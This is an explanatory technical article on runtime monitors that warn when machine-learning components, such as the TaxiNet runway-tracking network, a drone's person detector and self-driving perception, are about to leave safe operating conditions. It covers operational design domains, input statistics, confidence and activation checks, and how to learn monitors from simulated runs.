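# Runtime monitors that warn when a machine-learning system is about to leave its safe operating region

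## What does it mean for a system to be about to leave its operating domain?

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a machine, reads the available signals, and raises an alarm when they point to trouble. Engineers have long built such programs for safety-critical equipment. The classic monitor compares a reading, such as speed or pressure, with a limit that an engineer set in advance.

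That method runs into difficulty when the machine depends on a component that learned its behaviour from data, such as a neural network that interprets camera images. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) attributes this difficulty to the environment, because engineers can usually say what the whole system must do but do not fully know the conditions under which it will do it. A network that tracks speed signs may pass every test on a collection of photographs and still fail at high speed or in rain, because tests on photographs alone cover neither. A monitor for such a system has to recognise from the available signals, in time to act, that the system is heading into conditions where nobody should trust the learned component.

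### An aircraft on a runway

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that helps a taxiing aircraft follow the centreline of a runway. Boeing built it for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. TaxiNet uses pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's offset to the left or right of the centreline. A controller turns each estimate into a steering angle. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture, and the loop repeats, so a wrong estimate soon puts the aircraft in the wrong position. Torfah and colleagues ran this loop in the X-Plane flight simulator, so every runway excursion in their study was simulated.

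They treated the network as a black box, meaning that its inputs and outputs can be recorded but its inner workings play no part in the analysis. They did not know which images Boeing had used for training, or what gaps those images left. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to the whole machine. The exact rules governing the machine's motion and its controller are unknown, and the monitor has only the states it observed at a finite number of past moments. That monitor does receive the state itself, whereas on board the aircraft the most important part of the state, the true offset from the centreline, is missing.

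The specification is the safety requirement on the whole system, and a breach of it is a violation. For TaxiNet, it can be that the offset must not exceed 2.5 metres for more than 10 time steps. (Torfah and colleagues used a related formula in their experiment, under which the aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the simulation ended.) The requirement applies to the aircraft, not the network. One bad estimate does little harm, because the next good one brings the aircraft back. A small patch of skid marks on the runway may cause such a brief error, but a long stretch over the white line can cause a series of bad estimates that makes the aircraft drift off.

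A monitor often needs more than the latest reading, so it bases its verdict on signals from the last few time steps, called the observation window. With a window of 10 steps instead of one, it can tell a long band of skid marks from a patch. The prediction horizon is the number of time steps ahead for which the verdict is meant to hold. Torfah and colleagues set it at 5 for TaxiNet.

When the monitor's verdict is bad, it raises an alarm and a fallback takes over. For TaxiNet the fallback is manual control, though a simpler controller that stops the aircraft would also work. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual fallback as a verified controller that is safer but performs less well. Someone has to design the fallback separately. As *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari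 and colleagues, 2024) points out, a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot determine by itself whether the car should brake earlier from now on, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous roads.

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss is a violation with no alarm early enough for the fallback to work. A false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have met its specification for the whole prediction horizon. Not everyone counts a late alarm as a miss. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, simulates a car that approaches a parked one and brakes at every alarm. The moving car needs distance to stop, so it can hit the parked car even after a correct alarm. Cluitmans does not necessarily count this as a monitor error and tracks late alarms with a separate measure. For safety, it is better to count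 a late alarm as a miss, because the collision still happens.

### The written domain and the behavioural one

When engineers speak of a system's "domain", they usually mean a written specification of its operating conditions. SAE J3016, the standard for driving automation terms, defines the operational design domain, or ODD, as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". As quoted by Leahy and colleagues, the standard lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The European aviation regulator EASA adopted most of this wording. Its version, quoted in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), applies to the AI component of a larger system and adds that the component should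 function "as intended". DGITM's *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022), a French government document on how to define ODDs, calls the concept "founding but broad".

A concrete ODD looks like a checklist. Dario and colleagues use one for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a runway with distinctive markings and nothing in front of it. The aircraft must also be inside a cone of approach: between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees of it to either side, and with a roll of at most 10 degrees, among other limits. Ordinary instruments can check most of these items.

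But such a list only records the conditions under which the designers meant the system to work. The system may not work under them, and TaxiNet did not. For their tests, Torfah and colleagues described the environment in a short program. The time of day runs from 6 in the morning to 6 in the evening. It rains in a third of the runs, and dry runs may have any type of cloud or none. The aircraft starts anywhere along the first 2,000 metres of runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, and faces up to 30 degrees away from straight ahead. The program isn't an official ODD for TaxiNet, but it serves the same purpose because it lists the conditions the system was supposed to handle. Clear afternoons are well within those conditions, yet the simulated aircraft left the runway in most clear-afternoon runs.

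The likely cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which appears in the pictures at those hours and which the training images may never have included. The aircraft had far less trouble on heavily clouded afternoons, when it cast no shadow. Later training on images from clear afternoons removed the problem, so the aircraft could handle more conditions even though the written list had not changed.

A system can also work outside its written conditions. In the landing example, a picture taken from 3.1 nautical miles out violates those conditions, but nothing in the picture changes at the 3-mile limit, so a network that finds the runway just inside the limit will very probably find it just outside. Of the 12,212 synthetic images in the training set that Dario and colleagues adopted, 4,344 fell outside the cone. They removed those images before training, but a network trained on the full set would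 have seen many examples from beyond its official limits. Dario and colleagues accept in general terms that a network can succeed outside the ODD, but they leave the case out of their scheme because such inputs should never reach the network. The possibility is hard to dispute, though the evidence for it is thinner than for the TaxiNet failures, which were shown in simulations.

A monitor that only checked the written conditions would therefore give no warning on the clear afternoon, which is a miss, and would raise an alarm at 3.1 miles, which is probably a false one. Such a monitor is still useful because it keeps a system out of conditions that nobody designed it for, and an authority can verify and certify it because its rules are explicit, but it cannot establish that the system is safe within the written conditions.

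In 2022, Torfah's group proposed another meaning of "domain": the set of situations after which the system will in fact meet its specification for some time. They also called this set the ODD, and Cluitmans follows them, but it is clearer to keep "ODD" for the written list and call the behavioural set the safe operating region. A system can be about to leave one without being about to leave the other. At 5:55 p.m., an aircraft using TaxiNet is about to leave its written conditions, but it may be in no danger. The same aircraft may be about to run off the tarmac at 2 p.m. on a clear day, hours before it reaches any written limit.

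Dario and colleagues distinguish two more boundaries, both of which concern single inputs. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the component's training data. An out-of-model-scope input is one on which that particular component errs. Neither property implies the other, because networks succeed on some unfamiliar inputs and fail on some familiar ones. The safe operating region, by contrast, concerns the behaviour of the whole aircraft over a stretch of time, so the network can err on an input without the aircraft coming near a violation.

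### The formal definition

Write C for the set of all runs that the system can produce, unfinished ones included. A run τ records everything that happens at each time step, the true offset among it. Write obs(τ) for what the monitor's signals show of that run, φ for the set of runs that keep the specification, and d for the prediction horizon. An observation history σ belongs to the safe operating region D under the following condition:

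σ ∈ D if, for every run τ in C with obs(τ) = σ, and for every continuation τ′ of d steps such that τ followed by τ′ is also in C, the run τ followed by τ′ is in φ.

A system is inside its operating domain if every run that could have produced the observations so far still satisfies the specification when extended by d steps in any way the system allows. It exits the domain when this stops being true. A violation can then follow within d steps, but doesn't have to.

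The definition depends heavily on the words "in every way the system can go on". Cluitmans, who restates the 2022 definition, writes the continuations as arbitrary strings of d steps, with no requirement that the system could produce them. Taken literally, this means that when d is 11 or more, any history can be followed by 11 steps with an offset of 3 metres, even if the aircraft is on the centreline and would need to jump sideways to get there. That string breaks the specification, so no history is safe and the region is empty. Restricting the continuations to real behaviour of the system fixes this and fits the evident purpose of the definition.

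A longer horizon d can only shrink the region, and it brings the alarm forward. Suppose the 10 steps in TaxiNet's specification are consecutive, so that a violation is complete at the eleventh step in a row beyond 2.5 metres. With d = 5, the aircraft can leave the region only if it may already have spent at least 6 steps in a row beyond 2.5 metres, because 5 more steps could not otherwise bring the total to 11. With d = 20, an aircraft on the centreline may already be outside the region, provided that it could cross the 2.5-metre line within the next 10 steps and stay beyond it.

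Whether a history meets the definition also depends on which signals the monitor receives. If it receives only the time of day and the weather, an aircraft on the centreline and one that has been 3 metres off for eight steps can produce the same history, and the definition then excludes that history for both. A history that no run could produce, for example because a sensor has broken in a way that nobody modelled, passes the test automatically because there is no run to check. Monitor designers must handle such histories separately.

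"Every run" and "every continuation" are severe terms in a world with noise, where a rare gust of wind may be enough to spoil a good history. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, replace them with probabilities. For a run π so far, they define the risk as the chance of a violation within the next h steps:

r(π) = Σ P(π′ | π), summed over the continuations π′ of up to h steps that lead to a violation.

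Here P comes from the system's dynamics, so a sideways jump that the aircraft cannot make has probability zero and adds nothing to the sum. The monitor does not have access to π, so its estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average of r over all the runs that could have produced its observations, each weighted by its probability given those observations. A history in the safe operating region has an average risk of zero. In practice, a monitor raises its alarm at some threshold above zero, which allows a little risk in exchange for fewer interruptions.

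### Why the monitor must predict, and without knowing the outcome

The alarm has to precede the violation by at least the time the fallback needs, which is why the definition includes a lookahead of d steps. A monitor that waited for the violation would be simple to specify but of little use. By the time TaxiNet's aircraft has spent its eleventh step beyond 2.5 metres, it may already be on the grass, and a pilot who takes over then is too late to prevent an accident.

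Even the simple program would not work on board, however, because it needs the true offset. That number is available in the simulator, but on the aircraft there is only TaxiNet's estimate. If the shadow on the runway leads the network to report an offset of zero while the aircraft is 3 metres to the left, comparing the reported offset with the 2.5-metre limit will not reveal the error. Other systems have the same problem. Skurka and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that must keep a minimum distance from ground traffic as it lands. The requirement refers to where the vehicles are, but the monitor has only the positions that the sensors report. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues conclude more generally that one cannot derive the monitor directly from the specification, because the two use different variables. The connection between those variables has to be learned from data.

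Waiting also does not always show whether an alarm was right. Once the pilot has taken over, nobody can observe what TaxiNet would have done in the next five steps, so a false alarm cannot be told apart from a correct one. Cluitmans, whose simulated car brakes at each alarm, reports the share of runs with an alarm and the share with a violation, and judges a monitor by the balance between them. A simulated run without a monitor records the true offset at every step and everything that happens in the following d steps, which is why monitors of this kind are first developed in a simulator.

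## Which signals can the monitor watch?

A monitor on board an aircraft has no correct answer to compare with TaxiNet's estimate. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that this is true of perception networks in general, so a monitor can detect their errors only indirectly. Other kinds of machine learning have the same problem. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 publications and report that correct answers are often missing once a system is in operation, so engineers track changes in the data as a stand-in for performance.

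A monitor can draw indirect evidence from the surroundings, the network's input images, its outputs, or the intermediate values it computes. Reading the intermediate values requires access to the network's internals, whereas anyone can read a clock or an altimeter.

Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three types by what they check. An ODD monitor compares the operating conditions with the written limits. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the inputs differ from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's final output or internal values for signs of an error. Dario and colleagues place the first two in front of the network, because they can reject a picture before the network processes it, and the third behind it.

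Dario and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" more narrowly than usual. Many researchers apply the term to methods that examine a network's internal values. Dario and colleagues object that these values depend on both the picture and how the network interprets it, so an anomaly in them could come from either. They classify most methods labelled out-of-distribution as out-of-model-scope monitors.

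### Context sensors and written rules

The simplest monitor needs no access to the network. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built one for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. An air taxi must not land while people are on the landing pad, so the drone carried a camera and a network that detects people in its pictures. The network's written conditions included a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of at most 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll of at most 10 degrees either way. From higher up, people occupy too few pixels, at higher speeds the picture may blur, and a tilted camera shows people from an unfamiliar angle.

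Torens, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, describe how to turn such a list into a running program:

1. An engineer enters the conditions in a graphical tool as a tree, with branches for the environment, for fixed objects such as buildings, and for moving ones such as the drone. Each quantity gets a lower and an upper limit. It can also get warning limits slightly inside them, which for the drone's height are 25 and 45 metres.
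2. The tool exports the tree as a text file.
3. A script translates the file into RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. For every quantity it writes one line that declares an input stream, and for every limit it writes one line called a trigger. The trigger for the minimum height is `alt < 200.0`, followed by a message.
4. RTLola evaluates the condition on each new height value and displays the message whenever the condition is true.

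The 20-metre limit becomes a trigger at 200 because the written conditions and the drone's log measure altitude differently. In the conditions, "altitude" means height above the ground, in metres. The "alt" field in the drone's log holds height above sea level, in millimetres. Someone still has to match the two names, convert the unit and add the airfield's elevation by hand. That elevation must be about 180 metres, since limits of 20 and 50 become triggers at 200 and 230. A mistake in this step would produce a monitor that appears to run normally but enforces the wrong limits.

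The DLR team tried the generated rules on logs from real flights and on a simulated Boeing 737 that a script deliberately steered out of its limits. Those trials tested only the translation. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the limits themselves are any good, using 12 flights over an airfield with mannequins in place of people. Several flights deliberately broke the limits, for example at a height of 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. In a sample of 587 pictures from all the flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the pictures taken within the limits, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct.

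So the limits separate better conditions from worse ones. But the network still missed 13% of the mannequins when the drone was within every limit, and checking the limits gives no warning of those failures. The comparison also does not show how many correct detections a strict monitor would have discarded outside the limits.

Rules of this kind only work for conditions that a sensor can measure. An engineer can easily exclude cobblestones from an ODD, but the vehicle may have no sensor that can tell cobblestones from concrete. One remedy is to define each condition by a measurement. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They class rain as light below 0.25 centimetres per hour and heavy from 0.77, and their worst class of fog begins when visibility drops below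 60 metres. They then feed the measurements into a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, which gives a confidence score for the car's object detector instead of a plain yes or no. These definitions don't help if the necessary sensor is missing or broken. In that case, Torens and colleagues take the strict view that the machine-learning component is not safe to use.

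### Statistics of the input

No limit on height or speed covers a dirty lens. The drone therefore had a second monitor, which Torens and colleagues describe in their flight-test paper. It reduces each camera picture to four numbers between 0 and 1. Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by the maximum of 255. Saturation is the average strength of the colours, scaled in the same way. Entropy indicates how widely the pixels are spread over the 256 possible grey levels. If p(i) is the share of pixels at level i, the entropy is

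H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

which the monitor divides by its maximum of 8. A picture in a single shade of grey has an entropy of 0, and low contrast generally gives a low value. For the edge amount, the monitor applies a filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness, and counts the share of pixels with a strong response.

The designers compute these four numbers for every training picture and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, to each. They cut off the extremes, where there are too few training pictures to justify trusting the network. Dario and colleagues, who adopted the method for pictures of runways, suggest a cut-off such as the 1% quantile and reject a picture if any of the four numbers is out of range. If each range excludes 1% of the training pictures, the four checks reject between 1% and 4% of them in total, depending on how many fail more than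 one check.

A picture can pass all four checks and still be odd because it combines values that never occurred together in training. To catch such cases, Torens and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the picture's four numbers lie from the training set's average, accounting for the correlations between them.

On the last of the 12 flights, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same as on the other flights, so a monitor using only those three measures would have had little chance of detecting the tape. But the edge amount never rose above 0.01, while on the other flights it never fell below 0.1. Any threshold between these values would have caught every blurred picture. A monitor of this type depends on its designers thinking of the right thing to measure. The shadow that probably misled TaxiNet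 covers only part of the picture, so it may barely change averages taken over the whole picture.

SelfOracle, an early monitor for self-driving cars, leaves the choice of features to a neural network. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built it around an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then tries to rebuild the picture from the code. The autoencoder learns only from pictures of normal driving, so it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor measures the error as the average squared difference between the original x and the rebuilt picture x′, over all pixels and colour channels:

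e = (1/N) Σ (x − x′)², where N is the number of values in the picture.

Some versions of SelfOracle instead predict the current picture from the few before it and measure the prediction error. In either case, the designers collect the errors from normal driving and fit a gamma distribution, a curve that suits sums of squares. They use this curve to choose a threshold θ that the error in normal driving exceeds with only a small probability ε, such as 1 in 1,000. At runtime, the monitor tracks the error over time and raises an alarm when it passes θ.

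Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator to which they added darkness, rain and snow. In 72 simulations, it predicted 77% of the collisions and departures from the road, up to 6 seconds ahead, with false alarms in 1% of normal driving. They counted crashes and departures rather than errors on single pictures because nobody knows the one correct steering angle for a new situation.

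This was a strong result for 2019, but the set-up favoured the method. The added conditions were deliberately left out of the driving network's training data, so the test contained the kind of danger that an unfamiliarity measure can detect. The 1% also covers only normal driving, and excludes alarms in rain that the car would have coped with.

Later studies have used SelfOracle as a baseline for newer monitors. *MarMot* (2023) tested its monitor against SelfOracle and against methods that compare the outputs of several networks. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared SelfOracle with measures of the driving network's uncertainty and with ThirdEye, a later monitor that uses maps of the image regions the network attends to.

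Monitors of this type don't use any signals from inside the driving network. Stocco and colleagues consider this the monitors' main advantage, because the same monitor works with any network. The monitors do need pictures that represent what the network was trained on. The obvious choice is the network's own training set, which the *MarMot* experiments used for SelfOracle. The people analysing TaxiNet didn't know what pictures it was trained on. For a network like that, a monitor's designers would have to record normal operation themselves and hope that the recordings resemble the training pictures.

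### Is an unfamiliar input a dangerous one?

Input statistics are useful as a warning only if networks tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs and succeed on familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They mixed ordinary test pictures with pictures that they had altered or taken from elsewhere. Since they knew which was which, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector, one that rejects every altered or outside picture and accepts every ordinary one. They then counted how many of the network's errors this detector would have stopped.

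The experiment covered 27 mixtures, with two networks for each. Some mixtures contained objects that the network had no category for, so every answer about them was wrong. These mixtures were the most favourable for the detector, but it still missed more than 7% of the errors in the median experiment, because the network also misclassified ordinary pictures. The detector did worse on pictures with changed brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and on pictures with small changes designed to fool the network. In those mixtures it also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly.

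In one example from Guérin and colleagues, a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories was right on 93.7% of the originals. When they raised the brightness by a factor of 2, accuracy fell to 80.4%. It fell to 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. The series has no obvious point at which the pictures become "out of distribution". If pictures brightened by a factor of 2 count as out of distribution, a perfect detector rejects all of them, discarding about four correct answers for each wrong one.

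The 7% depends on how many foreign pictures are in the mixture, so it isn't necessarily typical of a vehicle in service. If only 1 picture in 100 shows something new and the network errs on 6% of the others, familiar pictures account for about 6 in every 7 errors, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss all of those. However, these experiments used single pictures of objects and house numbers, not vehicles, which can recover from a single error.

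Guérin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches rather than by its ability to recognise pictures from outside the training distribution. Their ranking of six existing monitors changed with the criterion. The criterion also affects how to build a monitor. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training pictures, and a monitor that learns from the full set treats those pictures as examples of safe input. When the researchers left such pictures out, one simple monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no extra rejections.

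*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set alarm thresholds, adopts this criterion and counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, wherever the pictures come from. The three-way division, which Guérin co-authored, treats unfamiliar inputs and errors on familiar ones as separate threats that need separate monitors. In the accompanying runway experiment, each type of monitor caught some errors that the others missed, though with many false alarms.

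SelfOracle's results and Guérin's are compatible, because unfamiliar input is a good warning sign when a car drives into a snowstorm that its network has never encountered, but a poor one for the errors the network makes in ordinary conditions.

### The component's output

A monitor can watch the network's own confidence, but this is often high even when the network is wrong. Networks that sort pictures into categories usually give each category a probability, and a monitor could raise an alarm whenever the highest probability is low. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of these, the network gave one digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

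The way the network computes the probabilities explains part of this. It first gives each category a score x, and then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

P(category i) = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ).

The probabilities must add up to 1 even if no category fits, so a digit classifier has to label a shirt as some digit. The exponential function also magnifies small differences between scores. With two categories and scores of 8 and 4, the higher one gets a probability of 0.98. Temperature scaling, which here means dividing all scores by 3 before applying the function, lowers this to 0.79. Cheng and colleagues were able to use temperature scaling to filter out a large share of the clothing pictures without spoiling the results on digits.

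Even after temperature scaling, the confidence comes from the same calculation as the answer, so if the network mistakes the edge of a shadow for a painted line, the mistake affects both. TaxiNet poses a further difficulty because it outputs a distance without a probability. The *MarMot* experiments estimated uncertainty for such outputs by running several driving networks on the same picture and measuring how much their answers varied. This requires extra networks, and networks trained on the same pictures may well agree on the same wrong answer.

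A monitor can detect more errors by comparing outputs over time. For example, an aircraft that taxis at 10 metres per second with its nose 5 degrees off the runway direction moves sideways at about 0.9 metres per second. A consistency monitor would calculate this movement from the speed and heading, compare it with the change in TaxiNet's estimate over the same second, and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than a set tolerance. It would detect an estimate that jumps by 3 metres, or one that stays at zero while the aircraft drifts away. It would miss an estimate that is always 3 metres too far to the right, which would make the controller steer the aircraft 3 metres to the left of the centreline. It could also miss an error that builds up slowly enough to stay within the tolerance at every step.

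Dario and colleagues list similar checks for networks that draw boxes around objects: whether a box has an implausible size or position, whether its label changes from one picture to the next, and whether an object vanishes. These checks use only the network's recorded outputs, so they work on a black box, but someone who knows the application has to define what is implausible.

### Inside the network

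A monitor with access to the network's internal values can look for signs of trouble before they reach the output. In 2018 Cheng and two colleagues proposed a simple method. The designer picks one layer and records which of its neurons are active, meaning above zero, for each training picture. Each picture gives a string of ones and zeros, and the monitor stores all these strings. At runtime it raises an alarm if the current string is not in the store. A more tolerant version raises an alarm only if the string differs from every stored string in more than a few places.

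*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) redefines an input as "out of model scope" if the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its answer normally relies. This definition would catch a picture that looks ordinary and produces a confident answer even though the network has not detected, say, the runway markings. A correct answer can also be out of scope if the network reached it without those features, whereas Guérin and colleagues always count a correct answer as in scope.

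None of this is possible with a strict black box. A company that buys a sealed perception system from a supplier can record only the system's inputs and outputs, so it has to build its monitor from those and from its other sensors.

### Signals that do not fail together

Besides access, another reason to prefer signals from outside the network is that some of them reveal faults that a single picture cannot. Suppose the camera freezes and keeps sending the same sharp picture of an empty runway. The brightness and edges are normal, an autoencoder rebuilds the picture well, the network gives a confident answer, and its neurons form a familiar pattern. Every monitor that judges single pictures from that camera will accept this one. Only a comparison with something else, such as the aircraft's speed, shows that the picture should be changing.

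Separate sensors avoid this common failure. The drone's height and position came from instruments other than the camera, which Torens and colleagues describe as redundancy. The redundancy was incomplete because the monitor and the network ran on the same onboard computer, and they note that certification would require independent hardware. They also describe an earlier project in which a monitor for TaxiNet used position and inertial sensors, as well as computer vision, to catch large deviations from the centreline. Where an aircraft has a second, trustworthy measurement of its position, that measurement is the best signal available. Many vision tasks have no such alternative, which is why engineers turned to neural networks for them.

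However, a signal that doesn't depend on the camera's condition can't reveal problems with the camera. When Dario and colleagues added blur, fog and noise to their runway pictures, the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the change. A system that has to handle both a dirty lens and a monitor that relies on the same lens needs some signals that depend on the camera and some that don't.

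*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, from Torfah's group, bases the monitor on a sequence of "monitorable observations". For TaxiNet, the time of day and the weather are good candidates because neither is measured through the wing camera, so a shadow across the runway does not affect them. These signals are coarse, and an alarm on every clear afternoon would also stop the minority of aircraft that would have stayed on the runway. They would also be useless if simulated runs had not shown that clear afternoons are dangerous.

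## How is a monitor learned from recorded runs?

No engineer wrote the rule that clear afternoons are dangerous for TaxiNet. Torfah and colleagues obtained it from simulated runs, with a procedure that treats the network as a black box throughout:

1. Describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random elements.
2. Draw scenes from this description and simulate the system in each one. VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for testing systems with learned components, automates this step.
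3. Check each run against the specification.
4. Reduce each run to the signals that the monitor will have during operation.
5. Cut these signals into windows of a fixed length.
6. Label each window safe or unsafe, according to what happened in the run up to d steps after the window ended.
7. Train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from the window. This classifier is the monitor.
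8. Run the system with the monitor, collect the monitor's misses and false alarms, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and go back to step 7. Stop when the monitor is good enough or no longer improves.

Recordings from real vehicles could replace the first two steps, but they would have to include the true outcome, such as the aircraft's actual offset, and enough violations to learn from. Producing a thousand runway excursions in a simulator takes only computing time.

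### Describing and sampling the environment

A Scenic program describes a scene using ranges instead of fixed values. In the TaxiNet program, the phrase `Plane at Range(-8, 8) @ Range(0, 2000)` sets the range of the aircraft's starting positions, in metres. For each new scene, VerifAI picks one value from every range. Scenic can also describe motion. According to *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021), the program then supplies a starting scene and a behaviour for each road user, and the simulator runs the behaviours.

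Six numbers define a scene for TaxiNet: the time, the cloud type, the amount of rain, the aircraft's position along and across the runway, and its heading. The simulator turns them into camera pictures. VerifAI therefore searches a small space of conditions instead of the vast space of possible pictures, and each failure it finds has a description people can understand, such as a clear sky at 2 p.m. A search through raw pictures might find only pixel patterns that no camera would record.

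The simplest way to search is to spread the scenes evenly over the ranges. VerifAI can also use the results of earlier runs to look where violations are likely. For that it needs to know how close a safe run came to a violation, so it gives each run a score called robustness. If the requirement is that the offset x must always stay within 2.5 metres, the robustness of a run is

ρ = min over all time steps t of (2.5 − |x(t)|).

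A run with a largest offset of 0.5 metres scores 2, one that reached 2.4 metres scores 0.1, and a violation gives a negative score. The search can then draw more scenes like the one in the second run. This finds violations faster, but it makes dangerous situations far more common in the data than in normal operation. That helps a classifier learn what precedes a violation, but the share of violations in the data no longer estimates their share in service.

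Developers used these tools to find failures before using them to build monitors. In one test from *VERIFAI* (2019), a simulated car changed lanes whenever it came within 15 metres of traffic cones, and the search found a scene in which the car began the change too late and hit a broken-down vehicle behind the cones. *Scenic* (2020) reports a larger test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 2,000 scenes on each of two maps. The driving program failed most often at intersections where the joining roads had four lanes and the turning radius was about 6.5 metres. To build a monitor, designers also have to record the available signals in the period before such failures, and in safe runs as well.

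### Cutting runs into labelled windows

The designers compute the labels from the true offset but leave it out of the monitor's inputs, because it will not be available on board. Torfah and colleagues also recommend leaving out signals that are available on board but unreliable. For TaxiNet, they would rather not use the camera pictures or the network's own estimate. Designers can also add signals computed from several readings, such as the change in the aircraft's heading. Such a signal can carry information from before the window starts.

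A short invented run shows how the windowing and labelling work. The aircraft crosses a band of skid marks, and the monitor's only signal is whether a skid mark is under the aircraft (1) or not (0). For simplicity, the specification is that the offset must never exceed 2.5 metres.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skid mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
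| True offset (m) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

With a window of three steps and a prediction horizon of two, the first window covers steps 1 to 3, and its label depends on steps 4 and 5. The window then moves forward one step at a time. The last window with two recorded steps after it covers steps 4 to 6, so the run yields four examples:

| Window | Skid-mark signal | Offset in the next two steps (m) | Label |
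|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8, 1.3 | safe |
| Steps 2–4 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.3, 1.9 | safe |
| Steps 3–5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.9, 2.6 | unsafe |
| Steps 4–6 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.6, 2.1 | unsafe |

In general, a run of T steps with windows of length l and a horizon of d gives T − l − d + 1 examples. The last two windows here are identical and have the same label, but in another run the same three readings could come before a safe stretch. Torfah and colleagues suggest resolving such conflicts before training, for example by labelling every copy unsafe.

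Cluitmans labels each window by checking only the single step that lies d steps after it. Under that rule, the last window in the table would be labelled safe because the offset at step 8 is back to 2.1 metres, even though a violation follows one step after the window ends. The rule works for collisions only if they last. In the simulator he used, two cars could pass through each other, so some windows in which the cars overlapped were labelled safe. He fixed this by stopping the car as soon as it touched the other one.

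For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues wanted to ignore brief excursions, so they labelled a window safe if the requirement held at 8 or more of the 10 time steps after the 5-step horizon. The label therefore depends on what happens 6 to 15 steps ahead.

Fixed windows also keep the monitor from relying too much on how a run began. A classifier trained on whole runs might learn that aircraft starting far from the centreline tend to fail, and keep raising alarms long after one of them has recovered. However, no complete window exists in the first few steps, so Cluitmans fills the gap with copies of the first observation, which makes the car appear to have been standing still.

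### Training and correcting the classifier

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the window. Each question compares one signal at one time step with a threshold, and the answer leads to another question or to a verdict. To choose the questions, the training program needs a measure of how mixed a group of windows is. Cluitmans uses the Gini impurity, which is the probability that two windows drawn at random from the group have different labels. If p is the share of unsafe windows, it is

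G = 2p(1 − p).

Half of the four windows above are unsafe, so G starts at 0.5. Splitting them by the oldest of their three readings gives two safe windows with a 0 and two unsafe windows with a 1, so the average impurity falls to 0. Splitting by the middle reading groups one safe window with the two unsafe ones, and the weighted average is 0.33. The newest reading is 1 in every window, so it can't separate them. The program chooses the oldest reading, and the monitor raises an alarm if the aircraft was already on a skid mark two steps ago. Four windows are far too few to justify a rule, but this rule does distinguish a long band of skid marks from the start of a band.

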